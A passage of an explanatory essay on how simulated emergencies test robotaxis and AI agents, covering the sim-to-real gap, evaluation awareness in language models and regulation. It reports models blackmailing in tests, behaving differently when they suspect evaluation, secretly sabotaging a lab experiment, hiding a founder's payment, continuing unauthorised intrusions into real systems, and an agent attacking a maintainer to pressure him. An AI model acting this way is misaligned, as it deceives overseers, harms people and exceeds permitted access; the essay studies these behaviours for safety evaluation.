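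*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to AI agents. Developers tend to check their results during testing, and if they stop as soon as the estimate looks low enough, it may be low only by chance. The paper's method gives an upper limit on the chance of an unseen kind of failure, and the limit remains valid however often the developer checks. On records of real coding-agent sessions, it gave tighter limits than a simple Good–Turing method corrected for repeated checking.

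Both methods assume that each observation is an independent draw from a fixed distribution, and an emergency violates this assumption in two ways. First, it changes the distribution, which is also a problem for forecasts of rare behaviour in language models. If the 10,000 incidents come from two ordinary years, the 1.2% doesn't apply to the hour after an earthquake, when most of what the cars encounter may be new. Li, Hays and colleagues extend their method to cases where the test tasks differ in a known way from those after release, but nobody knows in advance how an earthquake will change what a car encounters.

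Incidents in an emergency also arrive in groups. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 incidents were of the same type and came from a single flood. That type would not be among the 120 seen once, even though the fleet had experienced only one flood. A city would care about the chance that the next emergency is of a new kind, which a developer could estimate by counting emergencies instead of incidents. If the same log covers 40 emergencies, and 12 of them were the only one of their kind, that chance is about 30%. The estimate is rough because it rests on only 40 observations.

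The answer also depends on how the developer sorts incidents into types. If one type is "a car waits at a dark signal", the San Francisco blackout was not new for Waymo, because its cars had already been through smaller outages. Li, Hays and colleagues leave the definition to the developer, but they suggest counting a failure as new if existing fixes would not have dealt with it, which would make the blackout new. A developer who had chosen the broader type would have had a reassuringly low estimate on the morning of 20 December, before the blackout.

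The 1.2% estimate also doesn't measure severity. It includes any new type of incident, whether an unfamiliar road sign or a collapsed bridge.

### Can a capable system do without the list?

Driving examiners check some basic skills before granting a licence and trust that drivers will apply them in situations the test doesn't cover, such as a citywide blackout. Developers can make the same argument for autonomous systems, which may learn general skills from varied training and use them in situations that no tester listed.

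The San Francisco evidence gives this argument some support. Waymo's cars crossed thousands of dark junctions in worsening traffic, and most of those that stopped eventually drove on. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argued that the jams could have been resolved if the cars had been free to act without the human check. In a regional outage, Waymo can now instruct its cars to cross dark junctions without contacting a remote worker, according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026).

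This kind of change works very well in the queue example. If the cars request confirmation at 15% of dark signals instead of 30%, they send 60 requests a minute, and the 40 workers can keep up. But Waymo introduced the check to catch wrong decisions, so skipping it more often lowers the risk of a jam and raises the risk of a crash. The increase in crash risk depends on how often the workers used to correct the cars.

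The Cruise crash offers better support. The software had lost track of the woman as a pedestrian, but it braked because something was in the road ahead. When the car began to drag her, the software detected a slipping wheel and stopped the car, still without recognising that anyone was there. Koopman reports that the car might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet. Both safeguards came too late to prevent serious harm, but neither depended on anyone having imagined the situation. Rules like "stop if the car isn't moving as expected" can cover events that a list of scenarios leaves out.

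Floods are the main evidence against relying on general competence. By February 2026, Waymo's engineers could simulate a flooded street. In May, the company recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after one of its cars drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. It updated the software, but a car later drove into a flooded street in Atlanta, and cars stalled in San Francisco in November. These failures show that a company with enormous driving experience and an advanced simulator can struggle with a well-known hazard, although a few failures among millions of miles don't show that its cars usually handle water badly. This makes it hard to assume that the cars will succeed with hazards nobody has listed.

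Greater general competence would also reduce how often each car needs help, but it would not prevent some fleet-wide failures, because each car shares its software, remote staff and perhaps its depot's power supply with hundreds of others. Waymo has added an alert for sudden surges in requests about dark traffic signals, which should help in the next blackout. As the company describes it, the alert would not respond to a surge of requests about floodwater or fallen buildings.

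Developers could test the argument by removing every flood from the training data, testing the system on floods, and then doing the same with fires and blackouts. A system that coped with most of the kinds of emergency left out of its training would deserve more trust in one that developers hadn't listed. The test would be difficult to run on a system built from a model trained on a huge collection of videos, since some floods would probably remain in the data. It would also be limited to kinds of emergency that somebody had already thought of.

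## Does a system act the same when the emergency is real?

A car that stops at simulated floodwater may still drive into real floodwater. The *sim-to-real gap* is the difference between how a system behaves in a simulation and how it behaves in the real situation. It can arise because the simulator misrepresents the world, for example by showing floodwater as a flat blue sheet when real water at dusk looks like wet road. It can also arise because the system detects that it is in a simulation and acts differently as a result.

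These causes need different remedies. If engineers make the simulated water look realistic, the car should behave much as it would in a real flood, since ordinary driving software has no concept of a test. But a language-model agent may infer from an overly neat story in its inbox that somebody is testing it.

### Running the same scenario twice

Testers measure a simulator's errors by running the same system through the same scenario in the simulator and in reality, then comparing the outcomes. They can rebuild a recorded event, such as a near miss, in the simulator to see whether the simulated car brakes where the real one did. They can also write a scenario, simulate it and then stage it on a test track.

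*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality and distinguished two kinds of mismatch. A simulator that is easier than reality produces *false confidence*, because the system passes in simulation and fails on the road. One that is harder than reality produces *false alarms*, and engineers waste time on faults that exist only in the simulator. For emergencies, false confidence is usually the worse error, because engineers don't look for a fault that the test missed.

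*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compared simulated and real runs of a small car on indoor tracks, using two driving systems. One was a single neural network that turned camera images into driving commands. The other was modular, with separate software for locating obstacles by lidar, planning a path and following it. Each system drove an easy layout, a hard layout with one obstacle on a bend and another just after it, and a layout in an unfamiliar room.

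The researchers also tried two methods that fall between simulation and reality. With a simulated view, the real car drove around the room, but its software received only simulated sensor data. With a mixed view, the software received real sensor data with simulated objects added. The table shows how many runs ended with the car colliding or leaving its lane.

| System and layout | Fully real | Fully simulated | Real car, simulated view | Real car, mixed view |
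|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, hard | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not run | 3 of 3 |
| Modular system, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular system, hard | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular system, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not run | 0 of 3 |

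On the hard layout, the full simulation was wrong about both systems. The camera network failed in simulation but had no trouble on the real track, while the modular system passed in simulation but failed half of its real runs. These errors almost cancel out in the totals for both systems in the first room, where the real car failed 4 of 23 runs and the simulated car failed 5 of 23. A developer who compared only those totals would have thought the simulator was excellent and tried to repair the wrong driving system.

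To find out why the modular system failed, the researchers gave its planner the true positions of the obstacles, and the system then passed all eight real runs. The failures had not appeared in simulation because the simulated lidar data was too clean for the software to misread. With eight real and eight simulated runs, a split of four failures to none would arise by chance about 8% of the time, but this follow-up makes chance a much less likely explanation.

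The mixed view matched the real number of failures in every row. This is promising for emergencies because a developer could send a real car down a test track towards a simulated fallen tree. It would probably work less well for smoke, because the researchers combined real and simulated lidar data by keeping the shorter distance at each point. That suits a solid object, but smoke scatters some of the light and lets the rest through. The car was also small enough to drive around a four-metre track, so the results show that such errors happen but not how large they would be for a robotaxi.

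### Why emergencies are the hardest to check

Relatively few studies compare the outcomes that matter most, which are safety outcomes such as collisions. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies and found that only 34 reported these outcomes, while 107 measured how well simulated sensor data or perception matched reality. They point out that a more realistic image may not change how a car behaves, but a small timing error can change the result of a test in which the car only just stops. An emergency is likely to produce many such close calls.

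Data from real emergencies is also scarce. To check a simulated wildfire, a developer needs a record of a real car in a real wildfire. If a fleet has been through one, and the simulator correctly reproduces whether the car got out, that single match shows only, at 95% confidence, that the simulator gets no more than 95% of wildfires wrong. Twenty matches would lower that limit to about 14%. If engineers adjusted the simulated smoke until the outcomes matched, the match wouldn't be independent evidence.

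Developers can check parts of the simulation instead. Three of the studies in the review used chambers that produce artificial rain, fog or spray, and a developer could measure how a lidar performs in smoke in a similar way. This is worth doing, but a simulation can still be inaccurate when each part is accurate on its own. For example, a braking delay of a fraction of a second may be harmless in clear air but cause a crash when the lidar also detects obstacles late.

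Simulators also tend to be accurate only in conditions that somebody has measured. In the indoor experiment, the simulated car turned right almost as the real one did, but its left turns had a radius of about 1 metre, compared with 1.8 metres for the real car. The researchers suspect that the simulator's makers had calibrated it on right turns. Developers mostly have data from ordinary driving to calibrate on, so their simulators may be similarly inaccurate for driving in a wildfire.

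### Detecting evaluation awareness

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition, stated or internal, that it is probably being tested. Researchers look for it in what the model writes, its answers to direct questions and its internal activity.

The simplest way to check whether a model recognises a test is to read its stated reasoning. *Value Leakage* (2026) rates awareness from 1 to 7, where a 6 means that the model confidently recognises a test and a 7 means that this also shapes its response. Remarks about a "sandbox" or an "artificial scenario" count as awareness. This method misses models that recognise a test without mentioning it, and it requires access to the reasoning, which testers often lack. *Propensity Inference* (2026) changed features of a test, such as the level of oversight, to measure the effect on whether models said they were being tested. It had to leave out models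 whose reasoning wasn't consistently visible.

A tester can also ask the model directly whether a conversation is a test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark of 1,000 transcripts on which nine frontier models scored up to 0.83 overall, and up to 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would give 0.5. The wording of the question affects the score, and *EvalDetectBench* found that using the same prompts for every model underestimated awareness by up to 0.08.

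However, asking a model whether it was being tested may suggest the idea to it, and the model may not answer honestly. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) adds that a correct answer doesn't show whether the model had recognised the test while doing the task. Similarly, a person who ran down the stairs without wondering whether the alarm was a drill may work out that it was when asked afterwards.

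Researchers can examine a model's internal representations instead of relying on the model's own reports. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they described real use or an evaluation. They recorded a model's internal activity for both versions and averaged the differences to get a direction from tests to real use. They could then score any new prompt by its position along that direction. In all six open models they studied, the score at the best layer separated benchmark questions from real users' messages, with a result above 0.7 on the same scale.

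This method requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers rarely have. What looks like awareness of being tested can also be a response to differences in topic, style and length between benchmark questions and real messages. Heidari and colleagues think these differences are unlikely to explain most of the result because they used matched pairs. Even so, a model can contain information about whether it is in a test without that information affecting its behavior.

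The internal score and the models' stated awareness of being tested also disagree. When Heidari and colleagues gave the models 1,000 prompts from an honesty benchmark, at least 93.9% of each model's responses did not state any such awareness. The correlation between the two measures never exceeded 0.19, and for four of the six models it was no better than for a random direction. The correlation is low partly because the models so rarely mentioned a test. If only 6% of responses mention one, even perfect agreement would give a correlation of about 0.4. But a tester who relied on stated reasoning would still miss most of what the internal method detects.

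### Does suspicion change what a model does?

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* includes the best-known evidence that it does. In one version of the blackmail test, run 500 times, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment before acting.

| What Claude Opus 4 said | Share of runs | Blackmail rate in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| The situation was real | 21.4% | 55.1% |
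| It was in an evaluation | 64.8% | 6.5% |
| Neither | 13.8% | Not reported |

The model may behave well when it thinks it is being watched, in which case tests underestimate how often it would blackmail a real person. Anthropic raises this possibility but, like Salib, cautions against taking a model's stated reasoning at face value.

The split can't show that the belief caused the behaviour, because the researchers didn't control what the model believed in each run. A model already inclined to blackmail may have justified it by treating the situation as real, since blackmailing a fictional executive would be pointless. Or a chance difference early in its reasoning, such as whether it dwelt on the coincidence of the affair, may have affected both its belief and its action.

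Asking Claude whether the situation was real also seems to have changed its behaviour a great deal. Even if it blackmailed Kyle in every run in which it didn't commit to an answer, the overall rate would be only about 30%. Without the question, the rate was 96% when Claude had a conflicting goal and 86% when it had none. Anthropic suggests that models normally assume a situation is real unless they are prompted to consider whether it is. This is plausible, but the 55% rate when Claude concluded that the situation was real is still well below 86%, so being asked may have made it more cautious even then.

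To test for a causal effect, researchers have to change a model's belief themselves. In work published in September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deceptive behaviour, edited the models' reasoning. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, adding or removing passages in which a model recognised the test changed how often it took covert actions. This is stronger evidence than Anthropic's split, although a model might respond differently to an inserted passage than to one it wrote itself.

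Other experiments suggest that the effect varies. The same paper reports that when Abdelnabi and Salem altered models' awareness of tests by changing their internal activity, the size and even the direction of the effect differed between models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it vary independently. A developer therefore can't correct for awareness by, say, doubling every measured rate of harmful behaviour.

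Models that suspect a test don't always behave better. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed models in a fictional AI laboratory that was about to run an experiment the model had objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. It said the situation might be an evaluation in 12 of the 20, more often than any other model. It sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, a difference far too small to suggest that suspicion affected its behaviour. Lynch and colleagues can't rule out that the model recognised the test in all 20 runs.

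Models' awareness of being tested has already deprived developers of evidence. Heidari and colleagues cite a 2026 system card, a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks, in which Anthropic disclosed that an outside evaluator had declined to assess a model's alignment. The evaluator considered the results unreliable because the model's output so often included statements that it was being tested. Heidari and colleagues also cite reports of evaluation awareness in documents from Google and OpenAI.

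A model that behaves well in a simulated emergency may also act differently in a real one. The forum post *From 8B to Frontier* reports that recent models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 misbehaved in at most 1% of runs on the scenarios from *Agentic Misalignment*, while DeepSeek V3.2 still blackmailed in 94%. Better training may well explain the low rates, but the blackmail scenario has been public since 2025, and a model might also behave well because it recognises it.

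GPT-5.5's low scores on the older scenarios don't show that it would act well in an unfamiliar one. In one run of a newer simulation by Lynch and colleagues, it helped a company's founder hide a $35,000 payment to himself from investors and rewrote the record of the payment. It later refused to falsify the board's minutes.

### Mistaking reality for a test

A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real situation as an exercise. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that models in misconfigured evaluations had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The models had been told in their prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access, and for at least part of each exercise they mistook the real systems for part of the simulation.

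The models responded differently to signs that the systems were real. Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that they were real in all four of its runs but didn't stop. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 considered early on that it might be on the real internet, where its plan would be wrong, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems' calendars gave the year as 2026, which was the actual year. An internal research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic warns that three incidents are not a controlled comparison, so they can't establish that newer models are better at this.

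In these cases, believing that the situation was a test made the models behave worse, because the exercise had asked them to attack. In the blackmail test, models behaved better when they believed they were being tested. The effect of this belief may depend on whether the model thinks a test calls for restraint or for playing along.

Real emergencies often look staged. A single storm could cause a fire, a blackout and a manager's absence on the same evening, but the combination might look like something invented for a test. If an agent has learned from many simulations that such coincidences mean a test, it may be most likely to doubt what it sees when people most need its help. Testers could check for this by giving the agent records of real disasters and asking whether the events had happened.

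### What might help

The most direct remedy is to make scenarios more realistic. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) lists some of the cues that give a test away, including testing jargon, tools for submitting answers and unusually formal exchanges, all of which testers can remove. Lynch and colleagues gave models a project history and messages from coworkers, and the models from companies other than Google suspected an evaluation in no more than 2 of 20 runs. But Gemini 3.1 Pro voiced suspicion in 60% of its runs of the same scenario, so a scenario realistic enough to avoid suspicion in one model may still raise it in another. The researchers add that a model's silence doesn't rule out subtler forms of awareness.

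Realism also adds risk when an agent can act. An evaluation with a live internet connection is more convincing, but it lets the agent's mistakes affect real people. Anthropic has called for a wider discussion of how to weigh realism against this risk.

If researchers can't avoid making a model suspect a test, they may be able to suppress that suspicion. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes how Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity until it behaved in a test as it did with real users. They could tell that the method worked because they had created the difference themselves. Nobody knows how an ordinary model would behave outside a test, so researchers can't check whether its adjusted behaviour matches.

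*Replaying deployment data* means the tester doesn't have to invent a convincing opening. A developer takes a real conversation, removes the old model's reply and lets a new model answer. Real messages should contain fewer cues that the model is being tested, and the finding that models' internal activity differs between real messages and benchmark questions gives some indirect support for this approach. As with a replayed drive, the advantage fades once the new model does something different from the old one, because the tester then has to simulate how people and tools respond. Logs of ordinary use also contain few emergencies.

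Finally, developers can *compare simulations with incidents*. Anthropic knew of no such behaviour in real deployments when it published the blackmail study. Lynch and colleagues have since pointed to a case in which a maintainer of matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts, rejected code from an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him reverse his decision. This case is similar enough to the blackmail test to support the claim that agents can pressure people who obstruct them. It doesn't show how often they do so, because nobody knows how many agents accepted a refusal.

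A lack of known incidents is weak evidence of safety, since victims may not notice them. Anthropic managed to reach two organisations about the misconfigured evaluations, and neither had detected the intrusion. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 of its evaluation runs, and developers could search deployment logs in the same way.

Developers can use each real incident they find to test the simulator. They can rebuild the incident in simulation with the software version that was running at the time, keep the simulator's settings fixed, and record whether the simulated system does what the real one did.

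## When should a simulated emergency count as evidence of safety?

Even after engineers have compared a simulator with real incidents, a regulator still has to decide how much to rely on it when judging whether a system is safe. Rules for driverless vehicles generally accept simulation alongside other evidence, and some require the manufacturer to show first that the simulator is good enough to support the claim being made.

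### International vehicle rules

In June 2026, a UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) vehicle-standards forum adopted what *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. One of the two texts is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale, and the other also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. In July, the United Nations (2026) circulated the first text, which will bind the countries in the underlying agreement that don't opt out.

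Both follow UNECE's "multi-pillar" approach, which combines simulation, track tests, road tests, an audit of the manufacturer and monitoring of vehicles in service. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026), manufacturers must also document a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe.

The methods have different weaknesses. A simulator can repeat a bridge collapse a thousand times but may model the dust incorrectly. A track test can expose that error but includes little traffic. A road test includes real traffic but hardly any emergencies. Monitoring can find problems that the other methods missed, but only after those problems have affected someone.

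According to GlobalAutoRegs, a Japanese delegate who helped to lead the drafting said that the regulations rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. This makes it harder for a manufacturer to tailor a system to a fixed set of tests, but it also makes the assessment depend heavily on whether the assessor can recognise a weak argument.

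Under draft guidance, assessors may run confirmatory tests in simulation, including tests at the edge of the operational design domain or outside it, if the simulator can handle them (summarised by GlobalAutoRegs). They may also vary the manufacturer's scenarios to check that its evidence is representative. For example, if a car stops for floodwater at 40 km/h but drives in at 45 km/h, the original test was probably too narrow.

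The guidance is weaker on the number of runs. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to explain para. 7.3.2.14* (2026), which covers tests of a vehicle's fallback, encourages manufacturers to explain their choice of scenarios and justify how many they used. However, the drafters removed a reference to statistical methods for judging sample size. That seems a mistake, because a system can pass a small number of runs and still have a substantial failure rate.

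A UNECE amendment proposed in June would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain (the linked programs that make up a simulator). Assessors need this information. For example, they can't judge a simulated earthquake without knowing whether the simulator can model broken ground.

### A credibility assessment, step by step

A *credibility assessment* examines whether a simulator is good enough to support a particular claim. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, requires one when a manufacturer relies on simulation. The assessment covers what the simulator can do, how accurate it is, whether its data and algorithms are sound, how competently people use it, and whether it suits the task. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) has similar provisions for driver-assistance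 systems.

Suppose a manufacturer wants to use a simulator to show that its car stops before floodwater. With invented numbers, the assessment might go like this:

1. The manufacturer describes the simulator's scope and limitations. It covers standing water on flat roads in daylight, at speeds up to 50 km/h, but not darkness or moving water.
2. It documents how it manages the simulator, including the software version, the team's experience and the source of the data. If every simulated flood comes from photographs of puddles, the assessor needs to know.
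3. It assesses how much depends on the simulator. An error that could drown a passenger, and that no other test would catch, calls for stronger evidence than one that makes a ride less comfortable.
4. It *verifies* the software, which means checking that the program does its calculations correctly. If halving the simulator's time step changes the car's stopping distance from 20 metres to 24, something is wrong. Engineers also vary the inputs to find out which ones affect the result most.
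5. It *validates* the simulator against reality. A real car approaches shallow water on a test track, and engineers compare where it stops with where the simulated car stopped. They should set the acceptable difference beforehand.
6. It estimates the remaining uncertainty. If the real and simulated stopping points differ by up to 2 metres, a simulated stop 1.5 metres from the water isn't a clear pass.
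7. The approval authority reviews the evidence and can check it with physical tests.

The result applies only to the use the manufacturer described. An authority could accept this simulator for shallow water and reject it for earthquakes, where step 5 is much harder because nobody has a suitable set of real runs.

The assessment also concerns the simulator more than the choice of scenarios, so a simulator could pass every step without including the remote workers whose backlog stalled Waymo's fleet.

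### Autonomous weapons

The 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires rigorous testing of autonomous weapons in realistic conditions, against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. This is stricter than the vehicle rules in one respect, because an adversary looks for situations the developers forgot. The weapon must also complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended, or else stop or ask its operator before continuing.

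The directive requires new tests when a system changes after its initial operational evaluation, including through machine learning. Retesting after changes would also be useful for robotaxis and language models, whose developers update them often. The directive doesn't set a required number of simulated emergencies or a passing rate.

### What regulators did about robotaxis

After the December 2025 blackout, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and its Public Utilities Commission said they were looking into what had happened. Cyprus Mail reports that the DMV was also talking to Waymo and other companies about emergency response, and drafting standards for remote drivers. Neither agency announced that it would demand evidence from simulations.

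Under rules adopted in April 2026, California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires most manufacturers to complete 50,000 autonomous test miles and submit a description of their safety case before they can deploy ordinary driverless cars. If a car drove 50,000 miles without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as one in about 17,000 miles, and the test might not have included an emergency.

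Simulation has a limited role in these rules. A manufacturer that wants to change the conditions of an existing permit can support its updated safety case with "on-road testing or virtual simulation", but it generally still needs 25,000 test miles. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* says that a safety case may describe how testing covers "unknown unsafe scenarios". It also requires manufacturers to describe how they test their incident response plans, using methods such as simulations, dry runs and tabletop exercises, which assess the company's response more than the car's behaviour.

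The rules are more specific about human contact. Since July 2026, manufacturers have had to certify that their staff will answer an emergency line within 30 seconds. One dispatcher waited far longer during the blackout. Manufacturers must also direct their cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of a request from an emergency official. This is a good safeguard against unanticipated situations, because a fire chief can clear a street for a reason nobody predicted. However, manufacturers have to meet these limits even when many people are calling at once.

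A later California law, Senate Bill 1246, deals with that problem more directly. According to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026), it requires manufacturers to have enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote-assistance sessions and to send technicians to cars that can't move. A car that blocks emergency crews for more than 30 minutes can cost its manufacturer up to $10,000. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in September 2026, but most of it doesn't take effect until July 2028.

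The capacity rule's protection will depend on what "maximum" means. In the earlier example of 800 cars at dark signals, 60 workers would be just enough to keep up on average. If every car asked for help at the same moment, it would take 800 workers to answer them all immediately. A manufacturer that based its maximum on ordinary days might employ far fewer than 60. A simple simulation of the queue would make this assumption visible, but the law, as Legal 500 describes it, doesn't require one.

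Texas took a similar approach to California. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that, after robotaxis blocked emergency crews, the state will require licences, emergency response plans and stronger oversight. Firefighters can learn from an emergency plan how to move a stalled car, but the plan doesn't show how often cars will stall.

In July, the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, wrote to developers about what it called "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews. Later that month, Congressman Kevin Mullin announced the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act. KALW's *New federal bill would create safety regulations for driverless cars* (2026) describes the bill's 24-hour hotline and its process for officials to keep cars out of an area. SFist's *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis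 During Emergencies* (2026) adds that companies would have to provide standard emergency plans, and that Waymo supports the bill.

According to Legal 500, the bill was introduced on 3 August and the current Congress is unlikely to act on it. It would have NHTSA set minimum performance standards for how cars support emergency crews. NHTSA could conceivably use simulations to test those standards, but neither the hotline nor the emergency plan is proof that a car will behave well.

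California's order of 11 November 2026 was different because it banned Waymo's driverless freeway operations until the company produced evidence. Three Waymo cars had driven into a construction closure, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The DMV called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard".

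Waymo must now show that its corrections work. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the DMV will review evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations. Neither account says whether simulation will count. The DMV has reason to ask for more than simulation, because Waymo made corrections after similar incidents in May and its cars drove into construction zones again. Waymo can still test on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel, so it can also collect evidence from real driving.

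| Action | Simulated proof | Emergency plan | Human contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's blackout investigations | None announced | Under discussion | Standards for remote drivers in preparation |
| California DMV rules, April 2026 | Optional support for some permit changes | Required | Emergency line answered within 30 seconds |
| Texas rules, 2026 | None announced | Required | None announced |
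| Mullin's bill | None announced | Required if it passes | 24-hour hotline if it passes |
| California's freeway order | Evidence required, form not announced | Not the subject | Not the subject |

Regulators have mostly prepared for cars to fail and for people to deal with the consequences. This makes sense when nobody can predict the next failure well, but it leaves emergency crews with much of the work.

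### Earthquakes and mileage

After the blackout, Philip Koopman told Reuters, in an article carried by Cyprus Mail, that regulators would be "derelict" if they didn't require "some sort of proof that the earthquake scenario will be handled properly".

*What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) reports Waymo's claim that its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injuries or worse, over more than 270 million autonomous miles on the road. If these comparisons are sound, they are strong evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers in the conditions they usually drive in.

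The 82% figure, which is based on 270 million miles, is very weak evidence of how the fleet would perform in an earthquake. In early 2026, Waymo's fleet drove roughly four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour. If an earthquake made every car a thousand times as likely to have an injury-causing crash for one hour, adding that hour to the 270 million miles would lower the figure only to about 80%. The figure also wouldn't include an ambulance delayed by a robotaxi in its way, unless there was also a crash.

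Adding more ordinary miles doesn't solve this problem, because the relevant sample is the number of major earthquakes that the fleet has been through.

Even so, the mileage is relevant to a regulator's decision. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that a fleet prevents 100 injuries a year and a major earthquake comes once every 50 years. The cars would have to cause 5,000 extra injuries in the earthquake to cancel the benefit. A regulator who took every car off the road until the company proved the cars could handle an earthquake might therefore do more harm than good.

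Koopman's demand doesn't require a ban, however. He and Missy Cummings both suggested extra permit requirements once a fleet passes a certain size. That fits the blackout, where the problem was scale. The DMV's new rules allow it to limit fleet size (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026), so it could ask for evidence before each expansion.

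A simulated earthquake could show that remote staff would keep up if half the city's traffic lights failed and requests took twice as long as usual, or that a particular car drives into a particular gap in the road. The simulation couldn't give a trustworthy failure rate for earthquakes or prove that nothing else would go wrong. Demanding "some sort of proof" is reasonable if it means a list of specific claims, each tested with a simulation, a track test or a live drill.

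### Frontier AI

No 2026 law, company safety framework or safety-case proposal for frontier AI appears to require simulated emergencies, though some developers choose to include them in their tests.

The closest rules are more general. The EU's voluntary 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for evaluations of what models can do and what they tend to do, and lists simulations as one possible method. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks but doesn't prescribe an emergency test.

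The California law also treats behaviour in a test differently from the same behaviour elsewhere. Developers must report certain cases in which a model deceives them to get around their controls, but not if the deception happens in an evaluation designed to elicit it. This exception is reasonable because a developer that had to report every alarming test result as an incident might run fewer tests. But it also means that the state won't learn the results of simulated emergencies through this reporting duty.

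A regulator that wanted such results could borrow much of the credibility assessment. For a simulated inbox, the developer would describe who wrote the emails, which tools the agent had and which real uses the inbox was meant to represent. It would also vary the wording, including the tool names, which strongly affected o4-mini's score on PropensityBench. Validation would be the hardest step. A hospital has records of overcrowded shifts, so a developer could compare the simulated messages and the agent's actions with real ones. A developer couldn't make that comparison for a scenario in which an executive is trapped in a server room, because no company has records of such events.

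### What a report must state

To judge a simulated emergency, a regulator needs a report that includes at least the six items below, not just a statement that the system passed. The examples use invented results for a car and for an agent that summarises hospital records.

| Item | Car approaching floodwater | Hospital agent under time pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario source | 40 recorded floods, varied by an algorithm | Written by a language model from 12 shift logs |
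| Objective | Reach the destination, but never enter water deeper than 10 cm | The full instructions, including "finish summaries within five minutes" |
| Number of runs | 3,000 runs, 6 failures | 100 runs of each of 10 wordings, 90 failures |
| Variation | No failures below 45 km/h, 6 above | From 0% to 31%, depending on the wording |
| Validation | 20 track runs, with stopping points within 2 m of the simulation | Doctors judged the messages realistic, but no comparison with real incidents |
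| Known omissions | Darkness, moving water, remote staff | Other agents, shifts longer than an hour |

The source of the scenarios determines how far the failure rate applies outside the test. If an algorithm searched for floods that would make the car fail, six failures in 3,000 runs show how the car can fail, but they don't imply that it would fail in 0.2% of real floods.

The report should state the objective in enough detail for someone else to repeat the test. For the hospital agent, that means including the exact instructions and the names and descriptions of its tools. The report should also identify the version of the system and the rule for counting a failure, and confirm that the developer set the rule before the first run.

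Variation across wordings matters mainly for language models. The hospital agent fails 9% of the time on average, but a hospital that used the worst wording would see it fail 31% of the time. The equivalent for a car is to vary the speed, the light and the appearance of the water. In both cases, the developer should report the average, the worst result, and the number of runs behind the worst result.

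Under validation, the developer should say which parts of the simulation it compared with reality and how large the differences were. "None" is an acceptable entry if the developer claims only that a failure is possible in the simulation. For a language model, the developer should also say how it checked whether the model recognised the test.

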